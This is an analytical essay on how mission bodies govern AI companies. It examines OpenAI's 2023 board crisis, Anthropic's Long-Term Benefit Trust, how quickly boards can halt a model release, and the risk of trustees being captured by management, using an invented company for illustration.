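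Outside assessors could fill part of this gap. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that four research organisations would work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. The assessors would help the SSC most if they sent it their findings directly, before managers could edit them.

Even a well-informed SSC would have little authority over the people who run OpenAI. Its published powers do not let it dismiss an executive, protect a researcher from dismissal or set the safety budget, though it might achieve some of this by making a release conditional on more testing. If it halts a reckless project, the same managers can propose another the next month. A board majority can replace those managers, so a committee works best when the directors who support it are ready to do so.

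The lack of staff would be easier to fix. The Foundation's board makes the final decision on what help it reasonably needs from the company, so it could ask for a dozen full-time analysts who report only to the SSC.

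## What did OpenAI's 2023 crisis show about each form?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has no published power to dismiss an executive, but the nonprofit's full board had that power in 2023. Few mission bodies have had a stronger legal position, because the board's directors ran the business directly under the 2019 structure. They dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday in November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday.

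### Five days in November

On the morning of Friday, November 17, the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman was OpenAI's chief executive, Greg Brockman was its president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three worked elsewhere and held no shares in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo of Quora, Georgetown University researcher Helen Toner, and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

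These three and Sutskever decided to remove Altman. Sutskever had written the independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". In a 2025 deposition, he said he had kept the memo from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

On Thursday evening the four told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive the next day. Court filings examined by GeekWire show that Murati telephoned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its technology chief, Kevin Scott, only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. At noon, California time, the directors dismissed Altman on a video call and published their reason, which was that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). They also removed Brockman from the board but expected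 him to stay on as president. He resigned within hours, as did the head of research and a few other researchers.

That day Microsoft (2023) publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI and Murati, but in private it pressed for Altman's return. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital led other investors in a campaign to bring him back. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him.

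OpenAI's own managers were also pressing the board. According to Fried and Reiter, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director, Toner by Sutskever's account, replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the board's mission.

On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the livestreaming site Twitch. They told employees that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft "together with colleagues" to lead a new research team.

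In their letter on Monday, employees demanded that the whole board resign and reinstate Altman. They said they might otherwise move to Microsoft, which had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. Fried and Reiter counted 700 signatures out of 770 employees. By the end of the day there were 747, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Fan and Nguyen's figures are slightly lower. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier.

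On Tuesday, Altman and Microsoft's executives traded text messages about who should join a new board. Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, he testified in 2026 that OpenAI's insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The outgoing directors formally appointed their successors.

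Late that night, already November 22 on the East Coast, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and the economist Larry Summers. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, and the new board promised an independent review. The old directors did win a concession, since the settlement did not return Altman or Brockman to the board. Altman rejoined it in March 2024.

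### Why a legal majority was not enough

Under the nonprofit's certificate, directors could remove one another, which an ordinary company's board can't do. Four votes out of six were therefore enough to remove Altman and Brockman from the board and to dismiss Altman as CEO.

Microsoft had no vote on any of this. Its investment did give it a veto over "Major Decisions", according to a 2019 OpenAI memo that GeekWire found in the filings. The memo's examples included changes to the company's structure, mergers and a dissolution, but not the choice of chief executive.

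The directors had as much legal power on Tuesday as they had on Friday. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, so D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could still outvote Sutskever 3–1 after he changed sides. They could have refused to resign and kept Shear in office, but they could not make the staff work for him.

Employees had an unusually strong financial reason to want Altman back. Thrive and possibly other investors had offered to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close within weeks, in early December, and Fortune (2023) judged it "as good as dead" without Altman.

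Shares usually also discourage employees from leaving, because those who leave early forfeit their unvested shares. Microsoft's offer removed much of that loss. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and replace the shares they would forfeit. That is roughly $32 million for each of the 770 employees, although individual holdings must have varied widely. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI employee who applied.

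Researchers who leave an AI company normally also have to find enough computing power to continue their work. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power, so a team that moved to Microsoft could expect to train models on similar machines. Microsoft also said its long-term agreement with OpenAI gave it "full access to everything we need". It had strong bargaining power without needing to threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing supply, and it publicly promised to continue the partnership.

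Each resignation would also have made the next one more likely, because an employee who expected most colleagues to leave had little reason to stay at a company left with its name and its old models.

*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the job offer made the staff's threat more credible and "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission. Presumably she reasoned that on Friday the directors could hope to put OpenAI under a leader they trusted, but by Monday Altman would likely lead much the same people inside Microsoft, where no nonprofit had any authority over him. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably prefer to have him back at OpenAI.

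*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" if they have a large stake in a company's future profits. OpenAI had protected its directors from investors' votes, but superstakeholders could exert pressure without a vote. The chapter predicts that such pressure will push AI companies towards profit whatever their formal structure.

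Money probably doesn't explain everything the staff did. Sutskever said in his deposition that he was not worried about his own shares. At the trial he said he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Others may have been loyal to Altman, or angry that nobody would explain the dismissal.

No one knows how many employees would have left. In the letter, the signatories said only that they "may choose to resign", and Altman later told staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. The directors gave way to an untested threat, but they could have lost the company by testing it.

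### Was it about candour, preparation or control?

The best evidence about what went wrong came later. In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In spring 2026, many of those involved testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

Both sources need some caution. WilmerHale reported to Taylor and Summers, who owed their seats to the settlement, and the public has seen only the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024. Most of the trial witnesses had taken a side in the original quarrel. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled the board, because Musk had sued over whether OpenAI betrayed its founding purpose.

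The review and the former directors largely agree on the cause of the dismissal. WilmerHale found that trust between the board and Altman had broken down, and that the decision did not stem from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Toner testified to a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley spoke of "real doubts" about whether the directors could trust what Altman told them. Murati, who had supported his return, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and denied that he had tried to deceive the board.

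So the evidence suggests that the dispute was more about candour than safety. The two overlapped, though, because some of the alleged deceptions concerned safety reviews, and directors who can't trust the chief executive can't be confident about safety. Musk's lawyers claimed that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired as an expert by Musk's side, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

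There is also strong evidence that the directors prepared badly. WilmerHale found that they acted on a shortened timetable, gave important partners no advance notice, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to answer their concerns. They had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever, who had wanted Altman dismissed, said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

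Sutskever, for example, included the GPT-4 Turbo claim in his memo on Murati's word, without checking with the lawyer who supposedly knew the facts. He later admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review. A few weeks of investigation might have disproved this and other second-hand complaints, or turned them into evidence that the directors could show to Microsoft and the staff.

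The public explanation was accurate, according to WilmerHale, but it gave very little detail. Nadella testified that he could not get a clear answer from the directors about what Altman had done, and he called the episode "amateur city". McCauley said the directors heard, meanwhile, that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees and describing an "evil coup". The directors gave the staff no detailed account to compare with Altman's.

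The directors who removed Altman had a reason for secrecy. He sat on the board and had powerful friends, and if the directors had warned Microsoft a week ahead, they might have lost their majority before they could vote. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain why they had no fuller statement ready for Friday afternoon, or why they chose an interim chief executive who had less than a day to prepare and soon joined the revolt against them.

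Fried and Reiter conclude more broadly that putting such directors in control failed. They call the result "double trouble". The directors nearly wiped out the investors and also set back their own mission, because Altman stayed and several safety-minded researchers later left to found competitors. They argue that directors who answered to people with money at risk would probably have avoided the crisis.

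The crisis did endanger investors. The claim about the mission is less well supported, since it relies partly on the later departures of Murati and Sutskever, who had both signed the letter demanding Altman's return. Fried and Reiter say only that the crisis may have caused or hastened these departures.

They worry that mission directors can do too much, whereas the *Harvard Law Review* chapter expects such directors to achieve too little. The 2023 board fits both descriptions, since it had enough power to endanger the company but could not keep Altman out.

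Poor preparation, which people on both sides of the quarrel describe, best explains why the dismissal collapsed so quickly. A careful dismissal might still have failed, because Microsoft could have made the staff the same offer even if the directors had produced extensive evidence. The events are therefore weak evidence against majority control in general, but much better evidence that a majority needs a successor whom the staff will follow and some idea of what the company's main partner will do.

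### The same week under other structures

The answers in the table, and the reasons for them, are inferences, because nobody can know how the dismissal would have gone under a different structure. They assume that the people, the share sale and Microsoft's offer were the same, and that only the mission body's legal powers differed.

| Form of power | Could the mission body have dismissed Altman? | What narrower step was available? | Would the staff's threat still have worked? |
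|---|---|---|---|
| Phased majority, early stage | No, unless other directors agreed | Ask for an inquiry, with no power to insist | Probably not needed, because the dismissal would have failed |
| Phased majority, complete | Yes | Order an inquiry or hold back a release | Probably yes |
| Minority seats and a safety veto | No, unless other directors agreed | Refuse consent to a release until the safety records arrive | Probably not against a short delay |
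| Mission committee | No, but it could recommend dismissal to the full board | Investigate, demand safety tests or halt a release | Probably not against a short delay, but yes if the board dismissed him |

Under a phased majority, the outcome would have depended heavily on when the crisis occurred. Anthropic's plan, for example, gave its trust one seat on a board of five, then two, then three. On that schedule, a mission body with one seat would have lost a vote to dismiss Altman 2–3, even with Sutskever's support. With two seats and Sutskever's vote, it would have won 3–2.

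Under Anthropic's funding milestone, the mission body gains the right to a board majority eight months after the company has raised $6 billion. Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI in January 2023. If the whole commitment had counted at once, an OpenAI trust would have gained that right in about September, two months before the crisis. It might not have filled the seats by then, since Anthropic's trust was slow to fill its own.

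With the seats filled, the trust's directors could have dismissed Altman, and the staff would have had the same reasons to revolt. A stockholder termination clause like Anthropic's might also have given them a lawful way to win, since it would have let investors and employees with enough shares end the trust's power. Fried and Reiter suggest that this clause may be why Anthropic has avoided a similar crisis. That is possible but untested, because Anthropic's trust had no sitting majority until 2026 and has had no public clash with the chief executive.

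A separate trust would have had one advantage, though, because it could have agreed to Altman's return and kept its right to appoint directors. OpenAI's directors were themselves the mission body, so when three of them resigned, the power to choose future directors passed to the new board. With a trust in place, the staff would also have had to demand that the trustees give up their power, and fewer people might have signed a letter asking for that.

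In one version of the invented Fernhill AI, the mission body has two of seven board seats and a veto over releases. If OpenAI had been set up this way, the body's two directors would have lost a vote on dismissal 3–4, even with Sutskever on the board and on their side. But the body could have refused to approve GPT-4 Turbo until it saw written proof of the model's safety review. A delay of a few weeks would have annoyed Microsoft and many employees, but it would probably not have stopped the share sale or led 700 people to threaten to resign. Blocking OpenAI's main product for a year could well have led to the same threat.

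However, the veto would have been poorly suited to the actual dispute. The mission directors could have used it to make Altman document one safety review, but not to deal with a general loss of trust, because dishonesty is hard to define as an event that triggers a veto. They would have had to keep working with a chief executive they did not believe.

A mission committee would have suited the early stage of the dispute better. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could have formed one, with a budget for outside lawyers and the right to see safety records. The committee could have checked Sutskever's claims at their source and halted any model whose approval it could not confirm. If it found serious dishonesty, it could have taken the evidence to the full board, where dismissing Altman would still have required four of six votes. If the board had then dismissed him, Microsoft could still have made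 the same offer, but Nadella and the staff would have had a report to read before choosing a side.

The real directors could have done most of this under the existing structure. They could have used their majority to order an inquiry in October or to tell managers to hold back a release. They could also have waited until the share sale closed in December, when employees would have received their money and would have had less to lose by staying.

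## How quickly can each form act or stop an action?

OpenAI's directors could have waited a few weeks before dismissing Altman in 2023. But when a mission body learns on Monday that a dangerous release is due on Wednesday, its legal powers help only if it can use them within two days.

### Notice, votes and signatures

A board can act at a valid meeting or by written consent signed by every director. Delaware law leaves the notice period for a special meeting to the company's bylaws, which commonly require a day or two. Regular meetings, whose dates the board fixes in advance, need no further notice. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), the directors of a software company had dismissed its chief executive at a regular meeting without warning him. The Delaware Supreme Court let the dismissal stand and held that directors have no general right to see the agenda of a regular meeting beforehand.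 But if directors deceive a colleague about a meeting, a court may undo what they decided there.

Stockholders can act faster because, unless the charter forbids it, holders with enough votes can sign a written consent without asking the others. A trust that owns a whole class of stock can therefore remove one of its directors and elect another as soon as the trustees agree. But the new director can still be outvoted on the board.

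The table applies these rules to Fernhill AI, the invented company with seven directors. The hours are illustrative and rest on these assumptions:

- The trust, its directors and any mission committee learn of the release exactly 48 hours ahead.
- The chief executive is not a director, and can release a model alone unless Fernhill's rules require someone else's consent.
- Any director can call a special meeting of the board, and any committee member a meeting of the committee, on 24 hours' notice.
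- Directors need six hours to read the evidence, which they can do while waiting for a meeting.
- The trustees need 12 hours to reach a decision and two more to replace directors, and they have willing candidates ready.
- Managers obey valid orders, and nobody goes to court.

| Form of power | Time needed to stop the release | Time needed to dismiss the chief executive and name a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
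| Full appointment control, all seven directors agree with the trust | 6 hours, by written consent | 6 hours |
| Full appointment control, directors resist | 20 hours (12 + 2 + 6) | 20 hours |
| Phased majority, not yet complete | Can't order it without other directors' votes | Can't order it without other directors' votes |
| Completed majority of four, all agree with the trust | 24 hours, at a meeting | 24 hours |
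| Completed majority of four, directors resist | 38 hours (12 + 2 + 24) | 38 hours |
| Reserved veto over releases, held by the trust | None, since the release waits for consent | No power |
| Mission committee whose approval the release needs | None, since the release waits for approval | No power |
| Mission committee that has to order a halt | 6 hours if every member signs, otherwise 24 | No power |

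The difference between 20 and 38 hours comes from the investors' three directors, who won't sign a consent they oppose, so a majority has to call a meeting and wait out the notice period. A trust with full appointment control can keep replacing directors until everyone on the board is willing to sign.

Thirty-eight hours leaves little time to spare. If the trust hears of the release at 9 a.m. on Monday, the trustees decide by 9 p.m. and finish replacing directors by 11 p.m. The new directors can meet at 11 p.m. on Tuesday, ten hours before the release. If the trust hears 12 hours later, the board votes two hours after the release. All four of the trust's directors must also attend to be sure of a quorum.

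At OpenAI the overlap between the two boards saves time, because the directors don't have to persuade or replace anyone but themselves.

The step is harder at Anthropic than at Fernhill. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as "generally" having the authority to elect and remove its directors, but one exception concerns a "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for that seat or its removal of that director without cause, and the company's employees then vote on the decision. The trust could hardly count on winning such a vote within 48 hours. If the designated director disagreed with the trustees about a release, the trust would have at most three dependable votes out of seven, however quickly it replaced the others.

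Directors who expected the trust to replace them might also try to dilute its majority by adding seats to the board. Fried and Reiter explain that Anthropic's charter in early 2026 guarded against this by requiring the trust's consent to any change in the number of directors, unless the trust would elect at least half of the added ones.

A dismissal takes longer if the chief executive is a director, as at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The chief executive is unlikely to sign their own dismissal, so the board has to meet. A trust with full appointment control could first remove the chief executive from the board, but Anthropic's trust can't remove Dario Amodei because the general stockholder vote fills his seat.

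The times for a dismissal cover only the appointment of an interim chief executive. Finding a permanent successor usually takes months. OpenAI's board had two interim chief executives in five days in November 2023. Saving a few hours on the vote therefore matters little unless the chief executive is about to do something irreversible.

### What veto player theory predicts

*Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, helps explain these differences. A veto player is a person or group that must agree before a change can happen. Adding a veto player never makes change easier and usually makes it harder, because any new arrangement has to suit one more party. Change gets harder the more the players' wishes differ.

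Suppose Fernhill tests every model for four weeks before release, and its board would prefer one week. If the board can act alone, it cuts the period to one week. If the trust must consent and prefers three weeks, it will accept anything from two to four weeks, because every period in that range is at least as close to three weeks as the current four. The board can then cut the period to about two weeks. A trust that prefers six weeks will refuse any cut. If the trust also prefers one week, its veto makes no difference, a case Tsebelis calls absorption.

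A veto should therefore work well for a cautious trust that wants to keep an existing safety rule, but much less well for one that wants to strengthen it. If the rule requires four weeks of testing and the trust wants six, the requirement stays at four because the board won't agree to an increase.

Once a majority is complete and its directors agree, it needs nobody else's consent for most board decisions, so it could raise the testing period to six weeks in one meeting. A later majority with different views could cut it to one week just as quickly. The theory suggests a mission body should use its majority to set good rules and a veto to protect them.

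Tsebelis wrote about political systems, in which existing law usually stays in force if the players can't agree. In a company, the result of a deadlock depends on who may act without permission. If Fernhill's rules forbid a release without the trust's consent, deadlock means no release. If the chief executive can release a model alone, the release goes ahead unless everyone whose consent is needed to stop it agrees. Each person added to that group makes a dangerous release more likely.

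Stokel-Walker reports that an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone designated in his place, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can intervene. A committee needs a meeting and a majority to intervene, but it can hold up a release by doing nothing if the release requires its approval. The SSC has both powers, but because its contract is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether its silence is enough to delay a model.

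A mission body can also replace its directors overnight, while a party leader usually has to work with the same legislators until the next election. People can leave a company much more easily than a country, which is why OpenAI employees' threat to quit in 2023 worked almost like a veto.

### How OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT

The times in the table start when the mission body hears about the release. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, the nonprofit's directors could still stop any product by majority vote, but according to Fried and Reiter, they did not know about the launch until after it happened. Helen Toner, one of the directors, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board learned of it on Twitter.

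OpenAI's managers may have innocently failed to mention the ChatGPT launch to the board because they saw it as a minor product decision, and boards leave most of those to managers. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free "research preview", based on a family of models that developers could already use, and its staff did not expect a sensation. But it gained a million users in five days. Managers can honestly misjudge which launches matter, so a board with a safety mission shouldn't rely on them to decide which ones to mention.

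There is no sign that the directors would have blocked ChatGPT if they had known about it beforehand. They could still have withdrawn it afterwards, since it ran on OpenAI's own servers, although this would have annoyed many users. If OpenAI had published the model's weights, the directors could not have undone the release, because nobody can recall copies from other people's computers.

An advance-notice right lets the steps needed to stop a release start earlier, though it doesn't shorten any of them. With five days' notice, the slowest route at Fernhill would leave 82 hours to spare instead of ten. The trustees could use that time to study the test results or find the candidates that the table assumes they already have.

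If a chief executive launches a product without telling the board, a written notice rule also gives the directors a definite violation to investigate, and one that they can explain to employees and business partners. Without such a rule, the chief executive may only have shown poor judgement.

The notice rule has to cover the right events, though. The published examples of the trustees' notice rights at Anthropic concern transfers of stock and of capable models, not ordinary product launches. A 2023 agreement also lets the trustees request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Morley and colleagues explain that the company may refuse a request for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding an expense that clearly exceeds the benefit to the trust.

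A right to request information is less useful for catching surprises, because the trustees have to know what to ask about. They could partly solve this with a standing request for a list of every launch planned in the next month. Even then, they would depend on managers to keep the list complete, and people can skip a procedure, as happened with Microsoft's Bing test in India.

### Does the delay cost more than it saves?

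More notice and more approvals slow a company down. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says that Anthropic's managers and investors must now also get agreement from the trust or its directors, which "can throw sand in the gears" in a fast-moving business. He considers this a real drawback even if the structure works as intended.

One reply is that delay before an irreversible release may be the whole purpose of the extra approval. Suppose a new model would earn Fernhill $50 million a week, and a two-week review has a 1% chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise cause $20 billion of damage. The review costs $100 million in revenue and prevents $200 million of damage on average. It is worth having if the chance of catching such a flaw is above 0.5%.

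Now suppose that Fernhill could withdraw the model within a day and limit the damage to $1 billion. The same review would prevent only $10 million of damage on average, a tenth of its cost. Nobody can estimate these chances precisely, but the comparison suggests that publishing a powerful model's weights would justify a much longer wait than a small update to a product that the company can switch off.

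Competition weakens the case for delay. Fried and Reiter expect that when a company with a mission body gives up a profitable opportunity, companies without one will rush to take it. If Fernhill delays a model and a rival releases an equally dangerous one a week later, Fernhill has lost customers and protected the public for only a week. This objection is weaker if Fernhill is well ahead of its rivals, or if the review finds a flaw that it can fix quickly. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that mission bodies inside AI companies could benefit society, because governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-changing technology.

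Approval rules can also delay safety measures. If the trust must consent to every change in a released model, even an urgent security fix has to wait. The rule should let managers take a model offline or restrict its use immediately, and tell the trust afterwards.

Fernhill might also ask for a deadline, so that the trust's consent counts as given if it doesn't reply within ten days. This would stop an inattentive trust from holding up the company indefinitely. But the trust would have to meet and object in time, and trustees without staff could lose their veto by missing the deadline. A fairer clause would start the ten days only once the trust has received the complete test results.

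## Which form best resists capture?

A mission body can have enough time and still fail to act because its members have come to see the company as its executives do. This kind of capture is hard to prove because captured trustees vote the same way as trustees who have honestly changed their minds, so it is easier to examine how it could happen.

No form prevents every kind of capture. Investors have little chance of undoing the OpenAI Foundation's control, but most of the Foundation's directors also help run the company they oversee. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from management, but the founders and staff may be able to overrule them.

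### Who selects the members?

Of these forms, a mission committee is the most vulnerable to capture, because the board it may have to overrule usually picks its members. OpenAI gave most of the seats on its first Safety and Security Committee to its own employees.

The OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's trust and the old independent board at Ben & Jerry's are all self-perpetuating, meaning that their members choose their own successors. This keeps investors out, but a body that begins with a bias can pass it on indefinitely. At Ben & Jerry's, according to van den Hoek, each departing director was responsible for appointing a successor, so the new director's outlook could depend on one person's choice.

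Before OpenAI's new board took over after the 2023 crisis, Altman and Microsoft's executives had discussed who would be on it. That board and its successors have chosen every director since, with Altman taking part from March 2024. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes the directors who joined after the crisis as coming mostly from the top of government and the technology industry. They replaced people who had focused on AI safety.

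The later appointments are mixed evidence of capture. In July 2026 the board added the heads of two banks that are OpenAI customers, but in September it added Paul Christiano, a public critic of the industry's approach to safety. A fully captured board probably wouldn't have picked him, though one critic among 11 Foundation directors can't win a vote alone.

Anthropic's own board chose the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The trustees must still consult the company about their successors.

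### The turnover at Anthropic's trust

Only one of the five founding trustees, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is still in place. According to *Amoral Drift*, two had left by early 2025 and the trust had not replaced them by then. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that two more had finished their terms: Kanika Bahl, who runs the charity Evidence Action, and Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. *Amoral Drift* describes the first trustees as largely aligned with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI.

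Their successors come from national security, law, central banking and physics. Anthropic says the trust needs a wide range of expertise because AI will affect global health, international security and society as a whole. Mowshowitz thinks the trust now looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, which seems a fair description of its four current members. Ben Bernanke's reputation doesn't depend on Anthropic, which should make him hard to pressure. But a former central banker will probably need more help than an AI researcher to find a flaw in a safety test, and the most convenient help comes from Anthropic's staff.

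Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's departure is more troubling. When he joined the trust in January 2026, he planned to return to Stanford University that July to run two academic programmes. Instead, he went to work for Anthropic. Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, reported his appointment on August 4, less than seven months after he became a trustee.

There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee, and he gave up his seat when he took the job. But his move exposes a gap in the safeguards. Anthropic says trustees are paid only for their time and service, a rule that covers what they earn in office and not what they might earn later. A trustee who hopes to become an executive, and to receive the shares executives usually get, has a reason to stay on good terms with management. The trust could reduce this risk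 by barring former trustees from working for Anthropic for two or three years.

The newest trustee, Christopher Stubbs, had a weaker connection to Anthropic. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had helped Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences get access to AI models, including Claude. He dealt with Anthropic for a customer, which is less of a concern than working for the company.

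Trustees' one-year terms have mixed effects. *Amoral Drift* cites research on foundation-owned companies which suggests that keeping foundation directors apart from managers helps protect the mission. Short terms may help because they give trustees less time to grow loyal to management. But the same research suggests that these companies do best when the foundation's directors think of themselves as virtual owners, and trustees who serve only briefly are unlikely to feel that way. A trustee who needs colleagues' votes each year to stay on may also hesitate to disagree with them.

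### Anthropic's February 2026 decision on pausing

In September 2023, when Anthropic was worth about $4 billion, it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need before training more powerful models. If the models advanced faster than the safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes a longtime critic who says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". The image comes from Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them.

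In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Its prospectus from that October gives some idea of why. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow frontier development on its own, because it thinks this would do no good unless the whole industry joined in. The argument is serious, since a rival could overtake a developer that paused alone, but it was also available in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitments anyway. Competition and Anthropic's own value had both grown enormously since then, and it is hard to tell an honest reassessment from a response to commercial pressure when both would lead to the same decision.

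The trust's legal position in February was weak. It had the right to elect four of the seven directors, but even after Chris Liddell joined that month, it had elected only three of the six sitting directors. Those three could not have won a vote to keep the commitment on their own. The trustees could also have advised against the change, but their advice isn't binding. The result would have been the same whether the trustees had favoured the change or had objected and lost, so it can't show that the trust was captured.

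Nothing links the decision to the departures of Bahl and Robinson, although the timing may look suspicious because they had left only a month earlier. Robinson praised Anthropic's leaders when he left, saying he was impressed by how well their commitment to safety had endured.

A better test would be what the trust does with a full majority. Anthropic confirmed in April that the trust's directors had become a majority of the board, but the vacancy opened a month later, so they had very little time to restore the commitment by themselves.

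### Overlapping boards

OpenAI's version of full appointment control is especially exposed to board overlap, though this form of control is not in principle. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, unless someone has left. OpenAI defends this overlap as a way to keep its governance from fragmenting.

Even an honest director who spends most meetings discussing customers, competitors and growth will begin to see safety questions from the company's side. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still considers the present structure stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

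Christiano and Zico Kolter attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers, so they can hear the company's case without being responsible for its results. For directors who, like them, have no seat on the company's board to hold a majority of the Foundation's 11 seats, four of the nine directors who sit on both boards would have to leave the company's. Adding outsiders instead would take eight new directors and expand the Foundation's board to 19.

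None of Anthropic's trustees sits on the company's board, whereas the members of an ordinary mission committee are all directors. The holder of a reserved veto can be entirely separate from the company, but a trust that also appoints a few directors may come to rely on their opinions.

### Staff shares and "amoral drift"

The OpenAI Foundation is the mission body with the largest financial interest in its company. Its grants depend on the value of its stake, so a decision that lowers the share price also hurts its charitable work. Anthropic's trust has no such stake, but both bodies oversee companies in which nearly everyone else stands to gain from growth.

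The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, writing about listed companies, call the resulting pull towards profit "amoral drift". Suppose Fernhill AI, the invented company, is listed at $100 a share and keeps a profitable but dangerous product off the market. A bidder who plans to sell the product offers $120. A stockholder with 50 shares gains $1,000 by accepting, and their decision will almost certainly not determine whether the bid succeeds, so they may accept even if they would rather the product stayed off the market. If enough stockholders reason this way, the bidder wins. Fernhill's directors can foresee this, so they may launch the product themselves to raise the share price and keep their jobs.

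OpenAI and Anthropic are well defended against a takeover, since a bidder can't buy the power to choose most of their directors. *Amoral Drift* argues that these companies "may have solved for the wrong variable". They weakened ordinary stockholders, but "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers with large stakes who put pressure on OpenAI's board in 2023, have a stronger influence.

The sums are large enough to matter. The staff share sale that the 2023 crisis endangered closed in February 2024. *Amoral Drift* reports that the sale valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Shares worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have risen to about $2.8 million. People on fixed salaries have more reason to want a stable employer, because they lose their jobs if a gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds.

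Start-ups pay staff in shares partly because they lack cash. Anthropic no longer has that problem. By Mowshowitz's count, it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it could pay staff more in cash and less in stock. But rivals would still offer shares, and many of the best researchers would presumably want them.

*Amoral Drift* suggests tying some share awards to safety results, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust judging whether the company has met its targets. This would give the trust some influence over staff, but also give thousands of employees a reason to lobby the trustees. A harder problem to solve is that such awards typically pay out after three years, while a researcher's mistake might not cause an accident until year six.

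Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Lichtenberg. Each holds about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4% of the company. At a valuation of $2 trillion, reported before the listing, the 20% each founder keeps would still be worth more than $5 billion, so the pledge weakens their financial motive less than it might seem.

Forms that let the mission body dismiss a chief executive are the most exposed to pressure from staff, because that power is the most likely to provoke a revolt. Anthropic's board majority is exposed in two ways, since employees can leave and now also have votes on the trust's future. A reserved veto provokes less resistance if the mission body uses it rarely and for short delays.

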